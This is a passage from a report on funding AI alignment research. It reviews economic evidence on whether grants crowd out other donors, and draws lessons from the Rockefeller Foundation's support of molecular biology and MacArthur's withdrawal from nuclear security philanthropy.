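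In this example, somebody with less than $60 million would give nothing, because Ann and Bob already provide as much research as that person would want. Faias and colleagues cite a proof by the economist James Andreoni that only the richest person gives when there are enough potential donors. The alignment field similarly has one very large funder, though a simpler explanation is that few billionaires took the subject seriously until recently.

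### Why real donors react less

Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, count complete crowding out among the results that startled economists in 1986, partly because it seems such a poor description of how people behave. In Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, volunteers chose how much to contribute to a public good, and some also paid a tax towards it. Under the theory, the tax should not have changed the total. Instead, the taxed players cooperated more, and crowding out was incomplete.

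Andreoni's explanation is that people get satisfaction from giving itself, which economists call a warm glow. Donors who want to found an institute won't get that satisfaction from seeing somebody else's money found it. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, complain that the term has become a catch-all. It can cover habit, reputation, a sense of duty or the wish to avoid guilt, and other people's money may affect each of these differently.

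Donors can't change their giving in response to a grant they don't know about, so ignorance limits displacement, much as warm glow does. De Wit and colleagues point out that most donors know very little about how much public money a charity gets.

Sometimes a grant makes other people give more. Donors who can't judge a charity's work may take a grant as evidence that somebody competent has looked at it. A grant may also cover the fixed cost of starting. Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million to open, and two donors would each give $4 million, but only if it opens. Their $8 million isn't enough, so it never opens. A $2 million grant from a third funder would bring in the other $8 million. Once the laboratory is running, however, another $2 million may just let one of the donors leave.

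*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails if donors take their own influence on prices into account. A large donor in a small field is unlikely to ignore that influence, because a single hiring round can change what everyone else pays.

### What grants do to charities

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier estimates of how donations respond to government support. About two-thirds of the estimates were negative and one-third positive. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by $0.64 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.58 to $0.70. In data from outside the laboratory, donations rose by $0.06.

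Part of the gap comes from the set-up of the experiments. There are few players, and the experimenter tells them exactly how much the "government" has taken from them and given to the cause. De Wit and colleagues say both conditions should strengthen crowding out. But crowding out can also be hidden in real-world data. After a hurricane, for instance, both donations and government grants go up, so a simple comparison would suggest that the grants attracted the donations.

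To isolate the effect of government grants on private donations, economists look for something that changes the grants but affects donations only through them. Abigail Payne used the total that governments paid to individuals in each American state. This correction raised her estimate of crowding out from zero to about 50%, meaning that each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by about 50 cents.

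*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) took a similar approach to the 1985–2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mainly in social services, housing, food and employment. A $1,000 government grant reduced donations by $727, because the charities spent $137 less on fundraising and lost $772 in donations as a result. Unlike Ann and Bob, the donors hardly reacted to the grant itself, and if anything gave $45 more. After the saving on fundraising, a charity was $410 better off.

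Charities give up more than five dollars of donations for each dollar they save on fundraising, perhaps because staff dislike the work and donors tend to distrust charities that spend a lot on it. Andreoni and Payne suggest that a government could require charities to keep raising money as a condition of the grant. This rule would not help if the donors themselves were withdrawing. When the economists left out some types of charity, up to 30% of the crowding out did come from donors.

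British evidence points the other way. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) examined 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme between 2002 and early 2006. About 61% succeeded, and the median award was roughly £139,000. The study compared the incomes of winners and losers before and after the decision, and looked separately at close calls, where the same committee considered applications with similar scores and funded only some. Winners' total income rose by a little over 20% relative to losers'.

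Small charities, with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, gained almost exactly one pound of income over five years for each pound of grant, so the lottery money neither displaced other income nor attracted more. Charities with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million gained £1.64 per pound over five years. That would mean substantial crowding in, but the estimate is imprecise, and it falls to £1.11 when the comparison is limited to close decisions made at the same meeting. In that narrower comparison, the gain over the first three years was only £0.48 per pound. Any crowding in therefore came late, probably after the new project had found its own supporters.

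The lottery grants mostly paid for distinct new activities that the charities might not otherwise have raised money for. The American grants more often went to charities with established donors. Some evidence also suggests that charities that won lottery grants were less likely to close. For charities with incomes above £1 million, the awards were too small a part of the budget for the study to detect much.

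A first grant for a new project appears to add roughly its full value to the project's funding, while a grant to a mature charity may add less. This is encouraging for alignment, where most nonprofits are young. But Andreoni and Payne also found that charities in Canada received less from foundations after a government grant. Foundations employ people to assess charities, so they learn less from another funder's approval than an ordinary donor would. They can also easily see when a project no longer needs their money.

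### Whether donors replace lost science funding

Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding “Crowd In” Private Funding of Science?*, examined whether private funders would make up for planned cuts in American government science spending. Past government funding had not crowded out private funding, so there was no reason to expect private funding to rise when the government withdrew. Diamond estimated that a dollar of federal spending on basic research was associated with an extra $0.62 from industry.

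*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) tracks funding for 3,460 university fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 American institutions from 2010 to 2014. When a field's federal funding rose by 1%, its funding from nonprofits rose by 0.41%, from industry by 0.47% and from state and local governments by 0.22%.

These percentages are easy to misread because the federal government paid for 63% of academic research, while nonprofits, industry, and state and local governments paid for 5% to 6% each. An extra federal dollar was therefore associated with about four more cents each from nonprofits and industry and two more cents from state and local governments. In the life sciences at public universities, for example, an extra $224,000 of federal money was associated with an extra $12,800 from nonprofits and $8,900 from industry.

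Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that the federal money caused the other funding. They adjusted for fixed differences between departments and for earlier funding, but their model failed one of the standard checks. Federal and other funding could also rise together because a department hired a star researcher.

Computer science matters most for alignment. Across mathematics and computer science departments, the study found no reliable link between federal funding and funding from nonprofits or industry. Among the quarter of departments with the largest budgets, though, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit funding and a 1.21% rise in industry funding, the largest responses in the study. Companies presumably want to be close to the strongest groups. A donor who hopes to attract company money would do better funding those groups, but they are also the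 most able to raise it without help.

In the life sciences, by contrast, each federal dollar brought in $0.33 from other sources, according to *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, a study of 272 American universities by Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood. The increase was greater at lower-ranked universities and at those with little previous funding. This would make sense if federal grants signal a university's quality, since famous universities don't need that signal.

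The same economists later found that the relationship changed over time. Federal and nonfederal funding grew together while the National Institutes of Health budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. After that, nonfederal funding partly substituted for federal money at research-intensive universities. When their main funder's budget stops growing, established institutions can apparently find some replacement money, and weaker ones find less.

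Donors would struggle to replace government funding even if they were willing to try. Based on Lanahan and colleagues' figures for each source's share of funding, a 10% cut in federal funding would remove 6.3% of all academic research money, and nonprofits would have to more than double their giving to fill the gap. This became a practical problem in 2025, when the US government began cancelling research grants on a large scale. An earlier restriction gives some idea of the consequences. After the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, American output in that field ran 35% to 40% below the expected level, according to a study summarized by ITIF (2012), a think tank that favours more public research funding. Some private and state money flowed into the field, but not enough, or not soon enough, to prevent the shortfall.

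### Company research

Most studies of companies ask what happens to a firm's own research budget when the government gives it a contract or subsidy. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed about thirty of them. The careful studies leaned towards crowding in, but David and colleagues refused to treat this as a settled answer, because the studies covered such different programmes, industries and periods. A few of the results show how wide the range is:

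| Evidence | What happened to companies' own research spending |
|---|---|
| Norwegian electronics firms with matching grants, 1982–95 | No immediate change, followed by a lasting increase |
| 81 listed American firms in a grant programme for small business, 1990–92 | It fell by nearly a dollar for each dollar of grant |
| 147 Spanish firms, some with subsidized loans, 1988 | It rose on average, but complete displacement remained possible in 30% of firms |
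| American industries, in one study | It fell by $0.08 for each public dollar |
| American industries, in another study | It rose by between $0.07 and $0.74 for each public dollar |
| Energy research at 25 American firms | It rose by $0.06 for each dollar added and fell by $0.44 for each dollar removed |

The last row comes from Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer's interviews with research managers, which suggest that companies respond more strongly to losing government money than to gaining it. For each extra government dollar, companies added six cents of their own over two years and nothing more. For each dollar removed, they cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and another 19 cents in the third, possibly because a project often needs both funders and a company withdraws its share when the government does. The sample is small and old, but if the pattern is general, estimates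 from periods when funding grew will understate the damage from a cut.

Many of the positive results may also arise because firms that already do a lot of research are more likely to get public money, rather than because the money leads them to do more. Frank Lichtenberg found that firms with more government contracts also did more research of their own. When he looked at changes within each firm over time, the relationship turned negative.

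*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, uses defence research to measure how public funding affects companies' research spending. Wars and military strategy drive much of the growth in defence research, so the money often reaches an industry for reasons unrelated to that industry's commercial prospects. Across wealthy countries, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by about 5%. This is good evidence that public funding can increase company spending. However, a firm may invest in defence research because it hopes to sell to defence ministries, and a charity that funds alignment research does not offer companies that prospect.

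A fall in company spending is not always a loss. When American semiconductor firms joined a government-supported research consortium, they spent less on their own research. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who studied the consortium, thought the firms had stopped duplicating one another's work. Similarly, if three AI companies each build the same test for deception, a public version could let two of them stop, which would reduce company spending on the test. The field would be no worse off as long as those two companies spent the savings on other safety work.

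### When new money goes into pay

New money can displace research even if other funders keep their budgets the same, because it can make researchers more expensive to hire. According to David and colleagues, total research spending then rises, but the amount of research barely grows.

Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that a good part of any increase in American government research funding turns into higher pay, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists and engineers can't grow quickly. He found that federal research spending did raise scientists' pay, especially in defence-related specialities such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for firms that get no government money, and some of them will do less research as a result.

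The size of the effect depends on how many people enter the field when pay rises. Take a field with 100 researchers who each earn $200,000. If funders increase the $20 million salary budget by half, to $30 million, the result could be any of these:

| Extra researchers for each 10% rise in pay | Researchers after the increase | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $300,000 |
| About 5% | 114 | $262,000 |
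| About 10% | 122 | $245,000 |
| About 20% | 131 | $229,000 |

In the second row, the field has 50% more money but only 14% more people. A nonprofit whose salary budget stays at $5 million could once employ 25 researchers and can now afford only 19. It has lost about a quarter of its staff, even though no donor has withdrawn money. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when people leave a public institute for better-paid jobs at a donor-supported organisation.

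Some evidence suggests the wage effect need not be large. Moretti and colleagues found that company research grew because firms employed more research workers, not just because pay rose. Ohio State News' *Federal research funding has positive ripple effects* describes research in which university teams with more funding grew and published more papers, with no decline in quality. Employment grew faster among research and other staff than among faculty, which makes sense because laboratories can recruit and train junior staff sooner than they can add professors.

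*Heart of Darkness* (David and Hall, 2000) models how public and private research funding interact. According to a summary by David and colleagues, one of its results is that companies are less likely to increase their own research in response to public money when the government already funds a large share of the work in a specialized labour market. A given percentage increase in public funding then means hiring many more people from the same small group.

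In alignment, the effect probably depends on how long funders wait. In the short run, two new laboratories competing for people with several years of alignment experience will mostly raise those people's pay. Over several years, good salaries can attract people from the rest of machine learning, a much larger pool.

The alignment field buys too little computing power to affect the world price, and compute makes up nearly half the cost of a fellow in Anthropic's programme. If salaries were half of all costs, and half of any increase in salary spending went to higher pay rather than more staff, a quarter of the new money would be lost to higher pay. The share would be smaller still in a laboratory that spends mainly on automated researchers. But the people who can design experiments for those systems and check the results might then become scarce, and their pay could rise a great deal.

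### Reactions among alignment's funders

Alignment funding is closer to the Ann and Bob example than most charitable giving is. The field has few large donors, they employ specialists, and some of them publish their grants. They therefore have information that ordinary donors lack, and they learn less from each other's approval. As de Wit and colleagues note, foundations' incomes do not usually depend on government spending. Foundations would therefore have no tax to offset, and would cut back only if they thought public money had made their own less necessary.

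How funders use the money they free up matters more than whether they cut back on a particular project. Suppose a government pays for a $5 million project that a foundation had intended to support. If the foundation spends its $5 million on the next-best alignment project, the field loses no funding overall, but if it spends the money on pandemic prevention or leaves it invested, the field does lose funding. Either could happen, since several of alignment's largest funders also support other causes. Studies that look at one charity at a time cannot distinguish these outcomes, so their estimates of crowding out may overstate the loss to a field.

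The recent growth in giving doesn't settle whether one funder's money displaces another's. Nearly every funder in Manifund's table expects to give more in 2026 than in 2025, which would be surprising if each new dollar displaced most of another. But rapid progress in AI has alarmed all of these donors at once and made some of them richer, so their giving could grow even if some displacement occurs. Nobody knows what each would have given if the others had given nothing.

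A newer funder can reduce the risk of displacing other money by looking for work that others have no plan to support. The British lottery results suggest that small organisations with a new project are a good place to start. There should be plenty of them, since some grantmakers in the field receive hundreds of applications for a few dozen grants. A donor considering a large organisation with several major funders needs to ask those funders what they will do next.

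Companies profit from some alignment research and would pay for it anyway, which complicates donors' choice of what to fund. If a $10 million donation for better training on human feedback led companies to cut their own spending on it by $6 million, it would add only $4 million of research. The same donation for multi-agent safety would add the full $10 million if it displaced nothing. Work on human feedback would then have to be more than two and a half times as valuable per dollar of research to be the better choice. These figures are invented, and the econometric studies can't supply real ones because most of them examine subsidies to companies, while donors mostly fund outside researchers. Outside research can also attract company money by showing that an idea works. The case for avoiding profitable areas is therefore strongest where companies already know what to do and have the staff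 to do it.

When a donor leaves, the remaining donors could replace some of the lost money or cut their own giving. If they behave like Bob, a $10 million loss costs the field only $5 million, but if they react as Mansfield and Switzer's companies did, it costs more than $14 million. The smaller loss is plausible when donors can easily see the gap and have money to spare. The larger one is plausible when a laboratory needed both funders to stay open, or when small donors had relied on the large one's judgment and take its exit as a bad sign.

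Funders can influence which of these happens through the terms they set. The British lottery required applicants with incomes of £5 million or more to find at least a quarter of a project's cost elsewhere. A similar rule for large alignment organisations would keep them in touch with other donors and limit the decline in fundraising that Andreoni and Payne found, but it would be a poor rule for a new group with nobody else to ask. Donors can also match one another's gifts. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants make everyone better off when all the donors already give. In Ann and Bob's case, matching would move research funding from $60 million towards the $90 million that both would prefer, but only if neither would have given the matching money anyway.

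## Molecular biology: a field that donors started and governments took over

Donors sometimes hope that government funding will crowd out their own. The Rockefeller Foundation spent nearly two decades helping scientists apply physics and chemistry to living things, and Warren Weaver, who ran the programme, named the field molecular biology. From about 1951, the foundation cut its grants to American biologists because federal agencies had started paying for the same kind of work. Alignment's donors could reasonably hope for a similar outcome.

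### What Rockefeller paid for

Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took charge of the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He had about $2 million a year for all the sciences, worldwide. As he recalled in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958), that was too little to spread over every field, so in 1933 the trustees agreed to concentrate on biology. Physics and chemistry seemed certain to advance without extra help, while biology had less money than its promise deserved. Weaver's totals, with yearly averages worked out from them, were:

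| Period | What the money supported | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1932 | All natural sciences, from three Rockefeller charities | $43.8M | – |
| 1932–58 | Experimental biology, including molecular biology | $48.9M | $1.8M |
| 1942–58 | Agriculture | $28.6M | $1.7M |
| 1955–58 | Virus research | $4.9M | $1.2M |
| 1932–58 | Other science | $5.9M | $0.2M |

In today's dollars, $1.8 million a year would be between $20 million and $45 million, depending on the year it is converted from. That is less than a tenth of what donors are likely to give to technical AI safety in 2026.

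The older Rockefeller charities had mostly paid for buildings and endowments. One of them gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and Kohler (1976), in *The management of science*, calculates that only 1.6% of it went directly to research. From 1932 to 1958, by contrast, Weaver's division spent 62.5% of its money on research grants, 13.5% on fellowships, and less than 8% on buildings and endowments combined. Most of the rest paid for the foundation's own field stations.

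The typical early grant was small, about $6,700 a year for three years, or roughly $160,000 a year in today's money. It usually paid for a physical scientist and a biologist to try a new technique on an old problem. In Copenhagen, the physicist Niels Bohr and two colleagues used radioactive atoms to follow substances through the body. In Uppsala, The Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins separate by weight. Weaver had chosen 39 such projects by the end of 1934. At the average rate, they cost only about $260,000 a year together, partly because the universities provided the laboratories and paid the overheads.

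The fellowships funded training, usually abroad. About 1,400 people, including some in agriculture, held one between 1932 and 1958. Weaver thought fellowships were probably the safest way for a foundation to spend its money.

He also looked at what other funders were doing. Nutrition was important and growing fast, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it, so within that field he funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. In effect, he was trying not to displace other people's money, decades before economists had a model of such displacement.

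The programme was less secure than the foundation's endowment suggests, and it survived partly because of one trustee's patience. Between 1929 and 1933, the yield on the foundation's securities fell by more than a third, from 6.59% of their book value to 4.21%, and share prices were too low to sell. One trustee wanted to move much of the budget into studying crime, arguing that civilisation might not last long enough to benefit from basic research. Simon Flexner, who directed the separate Rockefeller Institute for medical research, doubted that a mathematician should be steering biology. A review in 1934 ended support for earth science and for general university research funds but kept Weaver's main programme. Kohler gives much of the credit to Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review and later became the foundation's president.

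### How much credit the foundation deserves

The Rockefeller Archive Center links the programme to many discoveries. Linus Pauling worked out how atoms bond in large molecules, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum showed how genes govern the chemistry of cells. To find the structure of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray images from King's College London, Pauling's ideas about helical molecules and earlier X-ray studies by William Astbury in Leeds. The foundation had funded Pauling, Astbury and the King's group.

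Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* concludes from lists like this that the foundation planted the field "almost singlehandedly". Weaver was more careful. He wrote in 1958 that every research grant is "an experiment without a control", since nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and that the foundation's money was often a small part of what a scientist received. He had been bolder in a 1936 progress report, when the programme was young and he had trustees to persuade, writing that some research "would not have occurred if this program had not been followed".

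Kohler partly sides with Weaver's 1936 view. Making biology more like physics was already a common idea by the 1930s, but Weaver added a way of managing science from outside. He drew up a plan, looked for people who could carry it out and often backed outsiders over the established leaders of a discipline. Few of his grants in biochemistry went to conventional biochemists. By the late 1930s, a new generation of researchers could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. Many of them came from the Rockefeller programme, and Kohler thinks this changed the direction of biochemistry in particular.

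The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged this picture in 1982, judging the Rockefeller Foundation's contribution to the new discipline more apparent than real. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. She accepts that Rockefeller was among the steadiest funders between 1930 and 1960, and that it sped up the study of life at the molecular level. But molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, and steady funding of earlier work need not have caused that. In her account, the foundation's policy was to move instruments and methods from physics into biology, which she calls a colonisation of biology by physics.

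The historians Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst replied to Abir-Am. Yoxen thought the foundation had done far more than supply equipment, because it selected problems, methods and experimental systems and so helped to change what biologists accepted as an explanation. Fuerst likewise held that biology had taken some of its questions, as well as its tools, from physics. Abir-Am answered them, and García Deister thinks Abir-Am had the stronger case.

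García Deister takes the criticism further. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how bacteria switch groups of genes on and off. Historians often present this as the answer to one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve. She argues that they are reading the later discipline back into the 1930s, when nobody had posed the problem in that form.

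Much of the disagreement is about what it means to start a field. There is good evidence that Rockefeller trained people and gave them tools before anyone else would. Abir-Am doubts that it created a discipline with its own departments, theories and identity, and those doubts are hard to answer because there is no comparison of the same decades without the foundation. The weaker claim is enough for a funder deciding what to do next. Even on Abir-Am's account, the money made the work happen sooner, and a donor who did the same for alignment would have achieved something worthwhile.

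### How governments took over

Before the Second World War, American government and industry each spent more on science than the foundations did. But as Kohler points out, they designed and carried out the research themselves, and university scientists looked to foundations for support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, gave out $140,000 in grants in 1938, about a thirteenth of what Rockefeller spent on biology in an average year. NIH's *Obligations from Appropriations* (1998) records how quickly that changed:

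| Year | NIH grants | Relative to Rockefeller's average for biology ($1.8M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | $0.14M | 8% |
| 1945 | $0.14M | 8% |
| 1947 | $4.0M | 2.2 times |
| 1950 | $28.1M | 15 times |
| 1955 | $40.4M | 22 times |

NIH's grants covered the whole of medicine, so only part of this money went to molecular biology or similar work. Prices also rose by about 70% between 1938 and 1950. On the other hand, the table leaves out the National Science Foundation, the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services, which had also begun to support biology. The exact ratio is uncertain, but federal money overtook the foundation's within a few years of the war and kept growing. NIH's budget for all purposes was $47 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

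During World War II, US officials gained experience in funding outside research by contracting with universities for work on radar, weapons, penicillin and malaria. NIH took over some of the unfinished medical contracts after the war. One drawback was that university research moved closer to the government's own aims, according to García Deister's summary of Susan Wright's account.

Voters wanted cures, which also gave politicians a reason to keep paying. NIH's *History of Congressional Appropriations, 1950* lists the money by institute, and most of the institutes were for particular diseases. Cancer received $18.9 million in 1950, heart disease $10.7 million, mental health $9.2 million and dentistry $1.8 million. Together these made up about three-quarters of the total. Congress did not have to care about the structure of proteins, because a biologist who wanted to study it could apply for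 a grant from the cancer institute.

This public money would have achieved much less without people ready to use it. By 1945 universities had laboratories, some built with Rockefeller grants in the 1920s, and scientists who knew the new techniques. The foundation's clearest contribution to the hand-over was helping to train people who could use the money. It probably did little to bring about the surge in public spending, which came from the war and from fear of disease.

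Other governments also took on the work. In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council set up a small unit in Cambridge for Max Perutz and John Kendrew, who were studying the structure of proteins. Rockefeller money had supported Perutz before the war. Watson and Crick were working in the unit when they found the structure of DNA in 1953.

### How Rockefeller left

The foundation reduced its American biology grants gradually. In about half a dozen cases, it made a large "definitive final grant" to a group it had supported for years. It gave a larger number of outstanding scientists flexible grants lasting five or seven years, with no instructions on how to spend them. A scientist could draw up to about 50% more than the yearly average in any one year and keep whatever was left. With $700,000 over seven years, for instance, a laboratory could spend $150,000 in a bad year and save the money in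 a good one.

These grants worked well alongside public money. Federal grants were short and tied to particular projects, so a scientist might have to offer a young researcher a job months before knowing whether the next grant would come through. With the foundation's money in reserve, the scientist could make the offer and pay the salary from the federal grant if it arrived. Weaver compared the flexible money to mortar, because a small amount holds many bricks together.

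The move to government funding had drawbacks. Public agencies rely on panels of scientists to judge proposals, so any one official has less freedom to back an outsider as Weaver had done. Kohler complains that public support has tended to follow practical ends or lack a discriminating vision. Depending on a government is also risky, as the American grant cancellations of 2025 showed.

Weaver planned the exit himself and moved the foundation's money, which biology no longer needed, into crop research that became part of the "Green Revolution". A donor that has handed over a field can still fund parts of it that the new funders neglect. In 1984 the foundation returned to molecular biology to work on rice, which fed much of the world but had received far less attention from plant geneticists than other staple crops. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, more than 700 scientists had taken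 part by the time the programme closed in 2000.

### A field that stayed small

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons in eight movements and fields that donors had tried to build. He concluded in *New Report on Early Field Growth* that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. One of his cases, American geriatrics, has had a much harder time than molecular biology.

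Geriatrics is the medical care of old people. The John A. Hartford Foundation made ageing its main concern in the early 1980s and has since spent several hundred million dollars on it, including on training and centres at medical schools, which Rockefeller also paid for. Few fields meet a more obvious need. Yet the United States has fewer certified geriatricians than in 2000, even though the number of people over 65 has grown by well over half.

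Funding for training could not raise geriatricians' pay. A doctor who specialises in geriatrics trains for at least an extra year and often earns less than a general physician. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, already paid for geriatric care, but it discouraged doctors from providing it by paying more for procedures than for the long consultations that frail patients need. Research on ageing fared better because NIH has had an institute for it since 1974.

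Weaver had met the same obstacle in biophysics. In 1938 he called it an "orphan subject" because good young physicists would not commit to a profession with so few permanent jobs. Building up the field would have taken professorships, laboratories and years of recruitment, and the foundation was unwilling to pay for all that. It concentrated instead on biochemistry and genetics, where universities already had departments that could hire the people it trained.

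### When donors can hand over

Rockefeller reduced its support after another funder arrived. For more than a decade before that, federal grants were negligible, and Weaver could not have known when they would grow. Donors can prepare a field for public money, but they have little control over when that money comes, so they need to be able to keep funding the field through a long wait. Nuclear security later lost a main donor before anyone was ready to replace it.

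A government also needs its own reason to fund a field. Congress wanted to fight cancer, and basic biology benefited from the funding. Alignment is harder to campaign for because it has no patients and the failures that worry researchers most have not happened yet. But governments readily fund security, and Britain has already rebranded its AI institute around it. Alignment researchers may have to accept labels they would not have chosen, as biologists did, while making sure that less practical work still gets done.

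The jobs matter as much as the grants. Molecular biologists could become professors, whose posts would outlast any one funder. Much of the independent alignment field works in young nonprofits that have no endowment or students and pay salaries a public research council may not match. A donor who wanted governments to take over eventually would put some money into university posts now, even if a nonprofit could produce results sooner. Because this would be slow, it makes less sense for a donor who expects the most important work to be over in a few years.

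Governments would also have to spend more to match donors now than they did in the 1940s. NIH needed only $4 million in 1947 to overtake Rockefeller's biology programme. To match what donors are likely to give to technical AI safety in 2026, governments would have to spend roughly 15 to 20 times Britain's entire Alignment Project fund every year.

Equipment may be the hardest part to hand over from donors to governments. Rockefeller paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States, and any university with enough money could then buy one and let its students take it apart. Universities cannot buy a frontier company's unreleased model, however much public money they have.

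## Nuclear security after the MacArthur Foundation left

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had been one of the largest donors to nuclear security for almost 40 years when it withdrew from the field in the early 2020s, though it still had plenty of money. Nobody was ready to take over. Rockefeller, by contrast, withdrew from American biology after federal agencies had started paying for it.

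### A small field with a few large donors

Nuclear security, as donors use the term, is work to prevent the use and spread of nuclear weapons. Governments make the decisions, and foundations pay outsiders to study them, propose better ones and keep rival countries talking. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* divides these outsiders into university researchers, campaigners and policy think tanks. As the Soviet Union broke up, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution planned how to deal with its unsecured weapons. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, MacArthur's grantees contributed to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

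MacArthur gave $460 million over three decades and then $100 million more between 2015 and 2020, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The other main donors were the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has given more than $160 million since 1983, and the Ploughshares Fund, which began in 1981. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 but made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

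Estimates of the field's size vary a good deal. Alexandra Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, used its grant data for one of them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, cited two others:

| Estimate | Philanthropy per year | MacArthur's part | MacArthur's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma, typical year | $47M | $15M | 32% |
| Longview, from a funding index for 2018 | $51.9M | $28M | 54% |
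| Longview, from ORS Impact | $81M | $36M | 45% |

The MacArthur Foundation reports making $100.8 million in nuclear grants from late 2014 to mid-2020, or about $17.5 million a year. The two higher estimates therefore probably come from years when it approved several large grants at once. In an ordinary year, it seems more likely to have provided a third of the field's funding than half.

Some grantees depended heavily on MacArthur. The Arms Control Association reported that the foundation provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget, enough to pay for about three of its 11.5 staff (*'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*). The director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that it received $335,000 a year towards a budget of about $1.2 million (Tierney, 2021, *'A big blow'*). A map of grants in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022)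 also shows a cluster of organisations with MacArthur's support and few other major funders.

### The bet and its evaluation

Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014 and closed 13 areas of work to concentrate its money on a few "Big Bets", each with a time limit. The nuclear bet aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur expected this to happen in four steps:

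1. Grants would pay for policy research, unofficial talks between countries and training.
2. Officials would learn about better policies and adopt some of them.
3. By 2025, the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons would be more stable.
4. By 2030, countries would negotiate an agreement on the materials.

MacArthur hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to check whether the plan was working. The firm's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) found good evidence for the second step. Grantees had contributed to decisions in the United States, Japan and Finland, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. They had also helped keep diplomatic channels open while relations between governments worsened.

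The evidence for the third step was much weaker. The United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties, and restraints on nuclear weapons were considerably weaker than in 2015. Negotiations on a treaty to ban the production of bomb material had stalled for reasons that grantees did not seem able to address. ORS Impact concluded that there was no "clear line of sight" to the 2025 goals unless the political situation improved and MacArthur changed its strategy.

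The board reviewed the programme in late 2020 and decided to end all of the foundation's nuclear grantmaking, earlier than it had planned. Staff told grantees in February 2021.

### Was the decision reasonable?

MacArthur's official reason for leaving was that it saw no clear path to its goal. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, gave a more general reason in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, saying that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot respond to new problems or support a more diverse set of grantees. The foundation was also ending its other three Big Bets, on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate change. Its new commitments include a campaign with 21 other funders to raise more than $500 million for local news.

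The MacArthur Foundation was not short of money. Krepon pointed out that rising share prices had increased its assets. Four years later, when the US government froze foreign aid, the foundation decided to give more, according to Fortune's *The MacArthur Foundation will increase giving by $150 million* (2025). The $150 million increase, spread over two years, totalled more than four times the nuclear programme's annual cost.

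Staff changes may also have influenced the board's decision. The foundation's president was fairly new, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme and was best placed to defend it, had left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund.

The grantees' best reply was that MacArthur had tested only one goal before abandoning the whole field. The Arms Control Association asked why the board had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. ORS Impact had listed several such opportunities, and the foundation warns that applying the evaluation to the wider field would misuse it. The findings justified giving up on the 2030 agreement, but to justify leaving the field, the board also needed reason to think the money would do more good elsewhere, which the evaluation did not examine.

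Grantees also objected to the deadline. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said people had been working on bomb materials since the 1960s and five to ten years was too short for a breakthrough. Tierney preferred to measure progress by the number of nuclear weapons, which has fallen from over 70,000 to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration. But the end of the Cold War accounts for much of that fall, and it is hard to say how much credit philanthropy deserves.

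Krepon argued that success in this field largely consists of things that don't happen, so every year without a nuclear catastrophe is a success for its donors. Such a year does meet the donors' goal, but it is very little evidence that a particular programme works. Suppose there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and a donor thinks a programme is equally likely to halve that risk or to do nothing. The chance of ten years without war is 95.1% if the programme works and 90.4% if it doesn't, so after a peaceful decade the donor should be only 51% confident that it works. Thirty peaceful years would raise that to only 54%.

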